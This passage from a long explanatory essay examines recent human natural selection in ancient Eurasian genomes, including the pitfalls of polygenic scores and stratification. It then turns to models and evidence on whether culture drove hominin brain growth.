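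| Wheat and the coeliac allele | Yes, from 11,500 years ago | Yes, the last 4,000 years | Probably not, since wheat harms carriers and the rise came late | Fails |

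## Which human traits recent selection changed

Selection in western Eurasia has left its clearest marks on the immune system, though nobody knows which infection favoured the coeliac allele. It is harder to tell whether selection since the start of farming also changed how people think and behave. Akbari and colleagues found hundreds of alleles whose frequency selection had changed in that time. This counts against a common assumption, described in Zimmer's (2026) report on the study, *Nature Is Still Molding Human Genes, Study Finds*, that a few hundred generations are too few for much evolution and that technology and farming must have overwhelmed it by now. The study's evidence about bodies is strong, but its evidence about minds depends on polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic effects to predict a trait and have misled geneticists before.

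### Finding selection in 15,836 ancient genomes

David Reich, the geneticist whose laboratory ran the study, explains in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* that it needed so many people because one person's genome provides only two copies of any variant, one from each parent. A single genome does hold a great deal of information about history, because thousands of ancestors contributed to it. In a sample of 100 people, an allele with a true frequency of 10% can easily turn up at 6% or 14%, and Hawks points out that some alleles in the study rose by only four or five percentage points. The team combined new DNA data from 10,016 ancient people with published data from 5,820 others and from 6,438 living people.

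A large sample doesn't solve the problem of migration, which can make an allele more common even if it is useless. Earlier studies tried to subtract this effect by treating later populations as mixtures of earlier ones, which works well only when researchers have DNA from the true source populations. Akbari and colleagues instead fitted one equation to each of 9.7 million variants:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = α + *st* + *g*.

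*p* is the allele's frequency in the population where a person lived, so the left side is its log odds. On the right, *t* is the person's date, *s* is the selection coefficient, α is a constant, and *g* adjusts for how closely the person's whole genome resembles others' in the sample. A European of 4,000 years ago with many steppe ancestors resembles steppe herders across the genome, so *g* accounts for the alleles inherited from them. An allele shows evidence of selection only if adding people's dates predicts its frequency better than this resemblance alone.

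The team then had to decide how strong a trend had to be to count. Geneticists usually divide an estimate by its standard error and, because they test so many variants, accept only results above 5.45. The results here were too widely spread for that rule, since the median of their squares was 4.75 times the value expected by chance. The usual remedy, shrinking all the results until the median matches chance, assumes that most of the genome is neutral. That assumption fails here because most variants sit so close to a selected site that people tend to inherit the two together.

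The team therefore calibrated the test against genome-wide association studies, which search the DNA of many living people for variants associated with a trait. Selection is more likely to act on a variant that affects a trait than on one that does nothing, whereas errors should be equally likely for both. Raising the threshold removes errors, so the share of trait-associated variants among the results should rise, then level off once nearly all the remaining results are real. The share levelled off at a threshold of 8.23, where it was about 5.2 times the share among random variants, so the team used that threshold.

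This reasoning has a weak point, because variants that affect traits cluster in the working parts of the genome, where selection against harmful mutations also changes the frequencies of neighbouring variants. When the team allowed for this, the excess fell to about 2.4 times but levelled off at the same threshold. They also simulated a population history like Europe's 1,600 times. Half of the simulations included directional selection, which steadily pushes an allele's frequency in one direction, and the pattern appeared only in that half. The threshold is therefore well supported, provided that the simulated history is realistic enough.

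At that threshold, the team found selection at 479 places in the genome, 69 of them in the HLA region, a dense cluster of immune genes on chromosome 6. Earlier ancient DNA scans had found 12 places in 2015 and 21 in 2024. Outside the HLA region, the estimates of *s* range from 0.43% to 4.3%, with a median of 0.86%. Five earlier scans had together reported 38 places outside that region, but only 18 of them passed the threshold. The team attributes most of the failures to mixing between populations, which the earlier studies had not fully corrected for. They estimate that directional selection explains only about 2% of the changes in allele frequency over the period.

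### Immunity, blood and metabolism

Several of the clearest cases probably involve disease. The allele for blood type B rose from almost nothing to about 10% over the last 6,000 years, while the allele for type A declined. An allele that raises the risk of multiple sclerosis rose from about 0% to 16% between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago and has since fallen. Over the same 4,000 years, a variant of the gene *CCR5* rose from about 2% to 8%. People with two copies of it are completely resistant to HIV, which did not exist in humans then. Geneticists once thought the Black Death had spread the variant, but its rise ended more than a thousand years before that epidemic. The plague bacterium had already been in western Eurasia for thousands of years, so earlier outbreaks could have caused the rise.

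Skin colour also changed. The scan found nine places in the genome where selection favoured lighter skin and none where it favoured darker skin. Akbari and colleagues suggest that northern farmers, whose food contained little vitamin D, needed lighter skin because it makes more of the vitamin in weak sunlight. If so, a change in diet altered selection on a trait unrelated to digestion.

To compare kinds of trait, the team measured the enrichment of each one, which is the share of its inherited variation that the selected variants explain, divided by their share of all variants. If the selected variants made up 1% of all variants and explained 5% of a trait's inherited variation, its enrichment would be 5. An enrichment of 1 means that they explain only as much as would be expected from their number.

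The last column of the table gives the number of standard errors by which selection was stronger in the Bronze Age (about 5,000 to 3,000 years ago in much of the region) than in earlier periods. Values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Kind of trait | Traits tested | Enrichment (95% interval) | Bronze Age against earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood, immune and inflammatory | 20 | 5.68 (3.12–8.24) | 3.96 |
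| Biomarkers (laboratory measurements) | 9 | 5.21 (3.17–7.26) | 3.07 |
| Cardiometabolic (heart, blood vessels, metabolism) | 20 | 2.07 (1.27–2.87) | 3.58 |
| Life history and reproduction | 7 | 1.89 (0.92–2.86) | 2.54 |
| Behavioural | 13 | 1.23 (0.99–1.46) | 1.96 |
| Mental, psychiatric and nervous | 13 | 0.99 (0.90–1.08) | −0.61 |
| All 107 traits, including 25 others | 107 | 2.43 (1.86–3.00) | 6.97 |

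Immune traits differ from psychiatric ones by far more than chance could explain. The difference between metabolic and behavioural traits is less certain because their intervals overlap.

The Bronze Age figures show that selection strengthened some thousands of years after farming began. They can't isolate the effect of adopting farming, because the paper's table combines the last foragers with the first farmers, although its text calls that period "pre-farming". After the Bronze Age, selection strengthened only slightly further, and no single kind of trait passed the usual threshold for significance.

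### Small shifts in many genes

A polygenic score is the sum of the estimated effects of a person's alleles on a trait, counting each copy. Akbari and colleagues calculated scores from 563 association studies and tested whether the average score had changed over time by more than ancestry and chance would predict. They also repeated the test using only the direction of each allele's effect, and compared each variant's effect with its selection coefficient. The results of 44 studies passed all three tests.

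Over 10,000 years, the genetic score for body fat fell by 1.04 standard deviations and the score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74. Scores rose by 0.74 for performance on intelligence tests, 0.63 for years of schooling and 1.12 for household income. Standard deviations are measured among living people, and each figure has a standard error of 0.12 or 0.13.

These trends seem to contradict the enrichment table, which shows nothing unusual for psychiatric traits and little for behaviour. The two results are compatible if these traits depend on many genes, because small shifts then add up. Suppose that *L* alleles each raise a trait by the same small amount, and that all of them have a frequency of 50%. If each becomes more common by Δ*p*, the average score rises by

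Δ*p* × √(8*L*)

standard deviations. (The average rises by 2*L*Δ*p* times the effect of one copy, while the standard deviation is √(*L*/2) times that effect.) If a single allele were responsible for a rise of 0.74, it would have to go from 50% to 76%, and the scan would probably find it. With 1,000 alleles, each needs to go only from 50% to 50.8%. Over 10,000 years this takes an *s* of about 0.02%, less than a twentieth of the weakest selection that the scan confirmed.

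The study's figures fit this account. One gene, *SLC45A2*, produces 52% of the change in the score for skin colour. But the trend for schizophrenia disappeared only after the team removed 825 places in the genome, and the trends for test performance, income and schooling only after it removed between 449 and 1,056. Enrichment also appeared for psychiatric traits when the team included variants whose individual links to a trait were too weak to be significant.

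The enrichment table therefore shows that selection on immunity was concentrated in variants whose frequencies changed a lot, but not that immunity changed more in total than behaviour did. We can't tell from the scores whether it did, because a standard deviation of a score is smaller than a standard deviation of the trait. If a score accounts for 10% of the variation in a trait, a shift of one standard deviation in the score corresponds to about a third of a standard deviation in the trait, although alleles missing from the score may have shifted as well.

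Chance also changes scores. If drift raised or lowered the frequency of each allele at random by about ten percentage points, the score would typically move by about 0.3 standard deviations, however many alleles it contained. But the combined effect of small shifts in a consistent direction grows with the number of alleles, so a score can reveal selection that is undetectable at any single site. Small errors in a consistent direction add up in the same way.

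### The height findings that failed

The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev explains the most important source of such errors, population stratification, in The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*. Stratification occurs when a sample contains groups that differ in both ancestry and environment. For example, northern Europeans are taller on average than southern Europeans. Even if diet were the only reason, an association study that included both groups would find that alleles slightly more common in the north were associated with height. A score built from those alleles would make northerners look genetically taller, and if northerners later moved south, the rising score there would look like selection for height.

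For about a decade, geneticists believed that natural selection had rapidly changed height in Europe. In 2019 two teams, led by Berg and Sohail, found that population stratification explained all or nearly all of the evidence. The 2026 study used height to check its own method. The trend in the height score was highly significant without a correction for ancestry (P = 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹) but was no longer significant with it (P = 0.21).

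Recent selection is harder to establish for behaviour than for height because estimates of genetic effects on behaviour are more confounded, meaning that more of the estimated effect comes from something other than the variants themselves. Comparing siblings helps measure this confounding. Parents pass on their alleles at random, so genetic differences between siblings are unrelated to their family's region or social class. Gusev reports work by Tan and colleagues, who ran association studies both in the usual way and within families. Confounding probably accounted for about 10% of the effect found by the usual method for height and body mass, and over 60% for cognitive performance and income. Smith and colleagues later traced part of the distortion in a large study of schooling to the difference between northern and southern European ancestry, and found that it carried over into scores calculated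 from ancient DNA.

Akbari and colleagues therefore needed evidence beyond their usual correction. Their best check used effect sizes for schooling from studies of living East Asians. The differences between northern and southern Europeans have no counterpart in East Asia, so they should not distort those effect sizes. The upward trend in western Eurasia remained, with P values below 0.0001 on all three tests. This is good evidence that European stratification did not create the trend.

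The family studies offer weaker support. With effects measured within families, the schooling score still rose, but the P values were 0.027, 0.016 and 0.029. Correcting for the 34 traits that the team tested this way would require a P value below about 0.0015, and the three tests used the same data, so they are not independent confirmations. The support may be weaker only because family studies are small. The paper reports both checks in detail only for schooling, so the trends in test performance and income are less secure.

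Hawks, who calls the scores the most controversial part of the study, raises a different objection. Association studies often pick out a variant that sits near the one with the effect, because living people usually inherit the two together. Ancient people may have had the nearby variant without the one that has the effect, so the meaning of their scores depends on how well those pairings have held over thousands of years. This problem should obscure a real trend more often than it creates a false one, since there's no obvious reason for the pairings to break down in one direction.

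### Change over time and differences between peoples

The 2026 study tracks allele frequencies over time in one region, so it does not compare West Eurasians with anyone else. Polygenic scores are also a poor tool for such comparisons, as Gusev showed by calculating them for samples from around the world. He began with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) because Tan and colleagues had detected almost no genetic influence on it in their data, which made the score close to meaningless. With effect sizes from standard association studies, the European samples still scored almost a standard deviation below the global average. When he switched to effect sizes estimated from families, four of the five groups moved to the other side of the average.

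The ranking of populations also depended on the method for cognitive performance, for which the data did show some genetic influence. European samples scored highest with the usual effect sizes, but African samples scored highest with effect sizes estimated from families. Changing one technical setting altered the order again. The scores contain different amounts of signal, noise and bias in each population, so their averages are not comparable.

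Some readers compared groups' raw scores anyway. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes (2026)* reports that, nine days after the team posted an early version of the study in 2024, a writer in the online magazine *Aporia* concluded that hunter-gatherers had been much less intelligent than farmers. But Europe's hunter-gatherers and its first farmers had different ancestry, and the study's equation is designed to control for such differences. A gap between the two groups' raw scores is the same kind of evidence that proved unreliable for height.

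Why Evolution Is True's *Andrew Sullivan on the ideological erosion of science* (2024), discussing the same early version, argues that even if selection acted on cognitive performance within Eurasia, it does not follow that selection caused differences between populations, which could have environmental causes. The researchers' own announcement, the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, includes the caution that "these results do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier".

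It is also unclear how far the findings apply beyond western Eurasia. Reich expects that other populations faced some of the same pressures. According to Hawks, the team's much smaller study of ancient East Asian genomes shows a similar pattern of evolution.

### Ability, motivation and other candidates

Even a real trend in the schooling score would not show which trait selection favoured. The association studies measured living people in industrial societies, but for most of the past 10,000 years there were no schools, intelligence tests or household incomes to measure. The same allele could have affected behaviour quite differently in a Bronze Age village. Akbari and colleagues found that these trends arose mostly before about 2,000 years ago and that the scores have hardly changed since. They also note that selection in Iceland over the past century has worked against alleles associated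 with schooling.

People stay in school for different reasons, including academic ability, motivation and their parents' money. One of the association studies the team used splits the genetic influences on schooling into a cognitive part, shared with test performance, and a non-cognitive part, which is the remainder. The remainder would include motivation and persistence, along with anything else that keeps people in school. The scores for both parts changed significantly over time, and the two changes did not differ significantly from each other. So selection may have favoured alleles that are now associated with motivation, but there is no evidence that it favoured them more or less than alleles for ability.

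The income score may have risen more because selection acted on something broader than test performance. But the scores come from different association studies and may not be equally accurate, which alone could produce a gap that large.

Brain size does not help to decide the matter either. The team found no significant trend in scores for brain volume, but this is little evidence against selection on ability, because the genetic correlation between brain volume and schooling is only 0.26. If selection had acted only on alleles associated with schooling, the score for brain volume should have risen by about 0.26 × 0.63, or 0.16 standard deviations. With a standard error like those of the other scores, a change that small would be very hard to distinguish from zero.

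Akbari and colleagues report that the alleles behind the decline in traits related to type 2 diabetes overlap strongly with those behind the rise in schooling, income and test scores. Selection against storing fat could therefore have raised the schooling score as a side effect, or the reverse. The decline in body fat fits the geneticist James Neel's "thrifty genes" hypothesis of 1962, in which genes for storing fat helped foragers through lean periods and became harmful once people produced their own food. The skeletons of early European farmers show signs of poor nutrition, which seems to count against the hypothesis. Akbari and colleagues reply that famines may have been too rare among farmers for extra body fat to be a useful defence. This is possible, but they offered the explanation after the fact, and the scores do not test it.

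Hawks suggests a social explanation. He argues that the people who left the most descendants were those who chose to live in large, growing societies despite disease, bad food and oppressive rulers, and that any alleles slightly correlated with those choices spread as a result. On this view, for example, willingness to put up with crowded villages could have mattered more than skill at solving problems. The neutral allele in Fogarty and Otto's simulations spread similarly, because its carriers were more likely to adopt a custom that raised their fitness. Hawks does not propose a test, and one would be difficult to design, because alleles that spread this way would show the same steady rise over time as alleles that helped their carriers directly.

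## Whether culture drove the growth of the human brain

Akbari and colleagues measured selection that took place mostly within the past 10,000 years, but nearly all of the human brain's growth happened long before that. The brain tripled in size over about four million years in the hominins, the lineage that led to humans after the split from chimpanzees. Some biologists think the brain grew because hominins learned from one another. If they are right, culture changed the genes that make culture possible, which is one form of the loop's fourth step.

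A large brain needs a good explanation because it uses so much energy. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, uses estimates of 313 megajoules a year to maintain a kilogram of brain and 30 for a kilogram of most other tissue. At that rate, a 1.3 kg brain uses about 140 more kilocalories a day than a 0.6 kg brain, for life. The larger brain must have helped hominins obtain more energy than that, or selection would have removed it.

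### From cultural drive to the cultural brain

In the 1980s the biochemist Allan Wilson suggested that large-brained animals evolve faster because of their own behaviour. When one animal invents a useful habit and others copy it, the population faces new conditions, which change selection. Animals with brains better suited to inventing and copying then have an advantage, so the process reinforces itself. Biologists call this cultural drive. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, found in simulations that cultural drive can occur in a social species whose surroundings occasionally allow useful but mentally demanding inventions. It was more likely to start if some of the copied habits helped the individual and others helped the group.

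Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, generalize the idea to many species. They propose that selection enlarged brains because brains store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal works it out alone or learns it from others. A second hypothesis, the cumulative cultural brain hypothesis, describes the special conditions under which this process runs away, as they think it did in humans. Either hypothesis could be true without the other.

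### The 2018 model step by step

The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals. Each individual has a brain of size *b* and an amount of useful knowledge *a*, which can't exceed *b*. Individuals inherit four traits from a single parent, with occasional mutations: brain size, the tendency to learn from others, the tendency to learn from adults other than the parent, and skill at picking knowledgeable teachers.

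In the first stage of learning, a young animal either learns alone or copies its parent. A lone learner acquires ζ*b* on average, where *b* is the amount its brain can hold and ζ is a fixed fraction. A copier acquires on average τ times what its parent knows, where τ is the fidelity of copying. If *b* is 50 and ζ is 0.5, a lone learner acquires about 25 units of knowledge, while one that copies a parent with 40 units at a fidelity of 0.9 acquires about 36. Both amounts vary at random, so a copier sometimes ends up knowing more than its parent.

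A second stage of learning represents a longer childhood. Individuals that learn alone try again, and copiers can learn from other adults, but those that copy only their parents learn nothing more. About a tenth of the individuals then move to another group.

Next, some individuals die before they can reproduce. The chance of dying is

*d* = (*b*² / 10,000) · e^(−λ*a*/*b*),

where λ is how well knowledge protects its owner. An animal with an empty brain of size 50 has a 25% chance of dying. If λ is 1, filling half the brain lowers this to 15%, and filling all of it lowers it to 9%. But a full brain of size 60 carries a 13% risk, so survival alone never favours the larger brain. Its advantage has to come from reproduction.

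In the model, a group can support more members if its average member knows more, and members who know more than others in their group have more offspring. The parameter φ sets the size of this second effect. At φ = 0.01, an individual with ten more units of knowledge than the group average has about 5% more offspring than an average member. At φ = 1, that individual has twice as many, and an individual ten units below average has almost none.

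Muthukrishna and colleagues ran each combination of settings five times for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years at human generation times. Under most settings the animals ended up learning mainly alone. In a few runs, brain size, knowledge, group size and copying all increased together. They counted a run as having produced cumulative culture only if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the average level of knowledge alone.

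| Condition for runaway growth | Parameter and range tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful copying | τ, 0.75 to 1 | Needs more than about 0.85 if the population already copies, and nearly 1 if it starts with lone learners |
| Capable lone learners | ζ, 0.1 to 0.9 | If too low, there is little worth copying; if too high, copying rarely pays |
| Mild competition within the group | φ, 0 to 1 | Most likely around 0.01, less likely at 0 or 0.05 |
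| Surroundings that reward knowledge | λ, 0 to 2 | Higher values support larger brains |

Copying must be faithful here, as in the 1976 model, where a useful skill died out if children learned it slightly too rarely. The need for copying also creates a problem at the start. A mutant with a larger brain than its parents can't fill the extra space by copying them, because they know no more than their own brains hold. Lone learners therefore have to build up a stock of knowledge before copying is worthwhile, which is why Muthukrishna and colleagues predict that our ancestors were already inventive. Strong competition makes the problem worse. When individuals with slightly more knowledge have most of the offspring, the fastest way to get that knowledge is to learn alone, and populations that rely on learning alone often go extinct.

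The model may exaggerate the need for nearly perfect copying, because copiers who learn only from their parents miss the second stage of learning. Muthukrishna and colleagues say that this "stacked the deck" against social learning. We also can't tell from the model whether ancient hominins met its conditions, because nobody has measured τ or λ for *Homo erectus*. Nor does the model measure brain size in grams, so it can't show that runaway growth should have stopped at 1.3 kg.

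The model predicts how traits should correlate across species. The table compares correlations among the simulated species with those measured in living primates. The middle column covers species that rely moderately on copying. The paper's examples are capuchins and chimpanzees.

| Traits compared | Simulated, mostly social learners | Simulated, moderate social learners | Living primates |
|---|---|---|---|
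| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.69 (0.36 allowing for ancestry) |
| Brain size and length of youth | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.61 |
| Group size and length of youth | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.57 |

The first two rows match fairly well, but the last two do not, particularly for the simulated species that most resemble living monkeys and apes. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that the comparison is imperfect because the second learning stage corresponds best to adolescence, which few animals have. Still, the poor match means the long childhoods of primates are not yet evidence for the model.

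### What other primates show

In *Social intelligence, innovation, and enhanced brain size in primates*, Reader and Laland (2002) found that learning from others, inventing new behaviour and using tools were all more common in primate species with larger brains. They searched the main primate journals for reports of these behaviours and collected data on 116 species. They corrected for how much researchers had studied each species, because well-studied animals such as chimpanzees would otherwise seem cleverer than rarely studied monkeys.

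The correlation between brain size and social learning was 0.69. Part of this reflects ancestry, since the great apes inherited both their large brains and much of their behaviour from a common ancestor and so aren't independent cases. When the analysis allows for that, the correlation falls to 0.36, and the variation in social learning that brain size accounts for falls from 48% to about 13%.

In *Coevolution of cultural intelligence, extended life history, sociality, and brain size* (2017), Street, Navarrete and colleagues returned to the question with a larger database of 184 species and newer methods for accounting for shared ancestry. They reported that social learning increased with brain volume, both absolute and relative to body size, and with group size and reproductive lifespan. They then found an error in the body masses they had used and, in a correction, withdrew the links of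 relative brain size with social learning, lifespan and group size.

The corrected estimates are still mostly in the expected direction. Street, Navarrete and colleagues (2019) report a positive link between social learning and brain volume across 150 species when body mass is held constant, but about 13% of the estimates are below zero. The figure is about 9% for group size and 17% for longevity. The link with absolute brain size remained after the correction, and it may be more relevant if the amount of knowledge a brain can hold depends on its total size. However, large animals have large brains for many reasons, and what needs explaining in humans is why the brain grew so much relative to the body.

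Other studies of primates disagree about which traits predict brain size. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017) reached the conclusion in its title using a larger sample than earlier work. *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* (Powell, Isler and Barton, 2017) found associations with home range, diet and whether a species is active by day, but little effect of group size. More worryingly, its results differed between two datasets even when the species and variables were the same. *Why big brains?* found diet in all its best-fitting models and some support for sociality.

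Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) combined 44 published analyses. Sociality and cognition were associated with absolute brain volume and the size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, while diet and life history were associated with brain size relative to the body. Whether the evidence favours the social or the dietary explanation can therefore depend on which measure a researcher uses.

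Even a stable correlation would not show what caused what. Fruit-eating might favour a larger brain, or a larger brain might require a richer diet. Richard McElreath, an evolutionary anthropologist, compares the problem to learning how racing cars work by plotting engine size against weight and shape. In *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018), he argues that the parts of such a system affect one another, so researchers need to build and test a model of how it works.

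Dunbar and Shultz also object directly to the cultural explanation. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, they say that animals need a group to spread information, but that this does not explain why they would accept the serious disadvantages of group living just to exchange it. They add that among baboons, the foraging skills of yearlings predict lifetime fitness. Baboons wean at about that age, so most of the useful learning seems to happen before youngsters could learn from the rest of the troop. This evidence comes from a single study of one species, and it leaves room for learning from the mother, which is also where the simulated animals start. The objection about group living is stronger, although animals that already live together for safety could learn from one another with little extra effort or risk.

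### Ecological, social and energetic rivals

The main alternatives to the cultural account are that brains grew to help find food or to deal with other members of the group. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, compared these explanations in a model that predicts brain and body size in kilograms. The model follows females, who divide their energy at each age between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain uses some of its share to learn and remember skills for getting food. A female may face nature alone, face nature with a partner, compete with another individual, or join a partner to compete against another pair. The researchers varied the mix of these four challenges and looked for the one that produced the brain and body size of a modern human.

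In the best fit, individuals faced nature alone in 60% of their challenges, cooperated against nature in 30%, competed as groups in 10%, and almost never competed as individuals. These percentages measure how common each challenge was, not how much it contributed to brain growth. Cooperation made the brain smaller, because a partner's skill reduces the need for one's own. Females that faced nature alone all the time evolved brains as large as those of Neanderthals, which were larger than ours. Competition between individuals either produced large brains on small bodies or made food so hard to obtain that growing a brain at all was no longer worthwhile.

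In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a brain of human size evolved only if young people kept getting better at finding food as they learned more, with returns that diminished slowly. The model doesn't include culture, but González-Forero and Gardner suggest that cumulative culture could explain the slowly diminishing returns, since someone who can draw on a whole population's skills has more left to learn. Anything else that kept learning worthwhile would have the same effect, and McElreath notes that few data exist on how quickly skills increase with age. Muthukrishna and colleagues regard the two models as potentially complementary, because both give human-like results when the returns to knowledge are high and competition within groups is weak.

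The 2024 version of the model, by González-Forero, follows evolution over time, while the earlier one calculated only the end point. It produces the approximate brain and body sizes of seven hominin species by changing the mix of challenges, the returns on learning and how partners' skills combine. González-Forero concludes that direct selection for brain size did not cause the growth. In the model, fertility depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles and survival is the same for everyone, so selection acts directly only on follicles. The brain grows because genes that enlarge it also lead to more follicles later in life.

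Whether selection directly favoured larger brains depends on what counts as direct. If a woman's larger brain helps her find more food and so have more children, selection favours larger brains in the ordinary sense. González-Forero calls this total selection, and in his model it initially favours larger brains throughout life. The model excludes direct selection on the brain by assumption, because the brain can affect survival and fertility only through energy. The useful result is that a hard environment and slowly diminishing returns on learning matter because they tie brain growth to later fertility.

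González-Forero writes that his approach shows why brains of human size could have evolved, not why they did. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025), he and Gómez-Robles propose choosing between models by comparing their predicted trajectories with fossils. This has become practical because a run now takes about four minutes instead of about three days.

Energetic accounts concern how hominins got enough energy to support a larger brain. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, a review of culture and the human life cycle, people meet the brain's energy needs with learned skills for obtaining rich food and with help in feeding mothers and children, which depends on institutions such as marriage and kinship. On this view, culture could have been essential to brain growth even if bigger brains were useful for something else. For example,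 a hominin who learned from her mother how to cut meat from a carcass could have supported a larger brain, which she might have used mainly to keep track of rivals.

### What culture existed when brains grew

The table compares the adult brain sizes that González-Forero and Gardner used with the archaeological record. The dates are conventional and approximate, and the species do not form a single line of descent.

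| Species | Years ago | Brain (kg) | Body (kg) | Culture found from the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4–1.6 million | 0.60 | 32 | Simple flaked stones |
| *Homo ergaster* | 1.9–1.4 million | 0.85 | 56 | Flaked stones, first handaxes, some use of fire |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million–100,000 | 0.98 | 55 | Handaxes in some regions, some use of fire |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000–200,000 | 1.16 | 54 | More regular handaxes, fire-making by 415,000 years ago |
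| Neanderthals | 400,000–40,000 | 1.44 | 66 | Varied stone tools, fire-making |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 to present | 1.31 | 51 | Everything since, including farming |

About four-fifths of the growth in brain size between *Homo habilis* and living people had happened by the time of *Homo heidelbergensis*, so farming, writing and cities can't have contributed to that growth. Larger bodies also explain part of the early increase, since *Homo ergaster* had a smaller brain for its size than *Homo habilis*. Brain size rose steeply relative to body size after that.

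The stone tool record is a problem for the idea that cumulative culture drove brain growth. In the 2018 metabolic model, the steep rise in brain size between *Homo ergaster* and *Homo heidelbergensis* requires a switch to slowly diminishing returns on learning. Yet stone tools hardly changed for most of that period, so they show no sign of a growing stock of knowledge for young hominins to learn. That knowledge could have been about other things, such as how to find tubers or where to dig for water, which leave no trace. Ordinary social learning is easier to defend as a cause, because the broader cultural brain hypothesis requires only that hominins had something worth learning from one another.

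Toolmaking did not always lead to large brains, either. *Homo floresiensis*, a small hominin from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 0.4 kg, though its remains were found with stone tools. Muthukrishna and colleagues could attribute this to a poor environment, where knowledge did not provide enough food to support a larger brain. But without an independent measure of how much food knowledge provided on Flores, that explanation would fit any result.

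If culture and brain size reinforced each other, brain growth should have sped up, and it did. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that most of the increase happened within species, and that it was faster in more recent lineages. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* compared four statistical models of how relative brain size changed in hominins and found that the best fit was one in which it accelerated towards larger sizes. This fits cultural drive, but it would also fit a feedback loop in which better food supported larger brains, which helped hominins find better food.

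The average rate of growth was still extremely slow. Brains grew from 0.60 kg about two million years ago to 1.16 kg about 600,000 years ago, or about a hundredth of a gram per generation over some 56,000 generations. A very weak but steady advantage would have been enough, or a stronger one that came and went. The fossils alone can't identify the cause, partly because nearly any benefit that lasted long enough could have produced growth at this rate.

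### Whether brains have shrunk since farming

If culture can enlarge brains, it might also shrink them. According to Muthukrishna and colleagues, a species that depends on copying would be pushed towards smaller brains if it lost either faithful copying or access to knowledge. The metabolic models suggest that brains could also shrink when people rely on a partner's skill and need less of their own. Cities offer many potential partners.

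In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva and colleagues (2021) looked for changes in the trend of brain size across 985 fossil and modern skulls. They found that growth sped up about 2.1 million and 1.5 million years ago, and that brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They proposed that brains shrank because groups had begun to store knowledge and make decisions collectively, so each member could manage with a smaller brain. They compared humans with ants, whose brains may become smaller in species where workers specialise.

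In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the data behind the proposed decline in human brain size. (The Holocene is roughly the past 11,700 years.) They objected that more than half of the skulls came from the past century, and that only 23, from places as far apart as England, China and Mali, dated from between 3,000 and 1,000 years ago. With so few skulls from the critical period, a difference between regions could look like a change over time. They also pointed out that a single worldwide date for the decline would be strange, because complex societies arose at different times in different places. Their analysis found no reduction since the origin of our species.

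In *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), DeSilva and colleagues replied that the open questions are when and why. The proposed date of 3,000 years ago now looks weak. A smaller decline that began earlier is more plausible, because some Ice Age people had larger skulls than most people today, though they also had heavier bodies. Any decline need not be genetic, because poor childhood nutrition also reduces growth. Akbari and colleagues found no trend in their scores for brain volume, which is weak evidence against a large genetic decline in western Eurasia.

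### What changed after the split from Neanderthals

The human and Neanderthal lineages separated roughly 600,000 to 800,000 years ago, and both ended up with large brains. If their common ancestor had a smaller brain, brains kept growing in both lines after they separated, and whatever caused the growth must have operated on both. The cause could be shared habits such as hunting, toolmaking and the use of fire, but not something unique to *Homo sapiens*.

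*The complete genome sequence of a Neanderthal from the Altai Mountains* (Prüfer et al., 2014) lists the fixed genetic differences between living people and Neanderthals and Denisovans, meaning those where everyone alive seemed to have the new version while the ancient genomes had the old one. The list includes about 31,000 single-letter changes, of which only 96 altered a protein, in 87 genes. *FOXP2*, the best-known gene linked to speech, is not among them, because Neanderthals had the same version of the protein. Five of the 87 genes are active in the part of the fetal brain where cells divide to produce the neocortex.

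The short list of 96 fixed protein changes doesn't limit how much the brain could have changed, although the claim that its architecture barely changed while culture took off rests partly on such lists. Prüfer and colleagues also counted about 3,000 other fixed changes that may affect when and where genes are active. Brain size depends on many genes, so it can change without any allele reaching everybody.

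One of the five genes, *TKTL1*, became the subject of a dispute. The modern human protein differs from the Neanderthal version by a single amino acid. In *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans than Neanderthals* (2022), Pinson and colleagues put both versions into the brains of mouse embryos. The modern version increased the number of basal radial glia, the stem cells that produce many of the neocortex's neurons, and the Neanderthal version did not. In ferrets, the modern version led to more neurons. Small clumps of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory had fewer of these stem cells when the team gave them the Neanderthal version. The team concluded that modern humans make more neurons than Neanderthals did, especially in the frontal lobe.

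Herai and colleagues (2023) objected that the difference isn't fixed, because a few living people carry the ancient version without any known effect on their brains. Pinson and colleagues replied that such carriers are extremely rare, and stood by their experiments. The experiments are good evidence that the change affects stem cells in developing tissue, but much weaker evidence about adult brains, since other genes could compensate and Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours. *TKTL1* lies on the X chromosome, and men have only one, so a man with the ancient version has no modern copy to make up for it. Scans of such men would test the effect on adult brains more directly than any experiment in mice.

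## Whether language changed too fast for genes to follow

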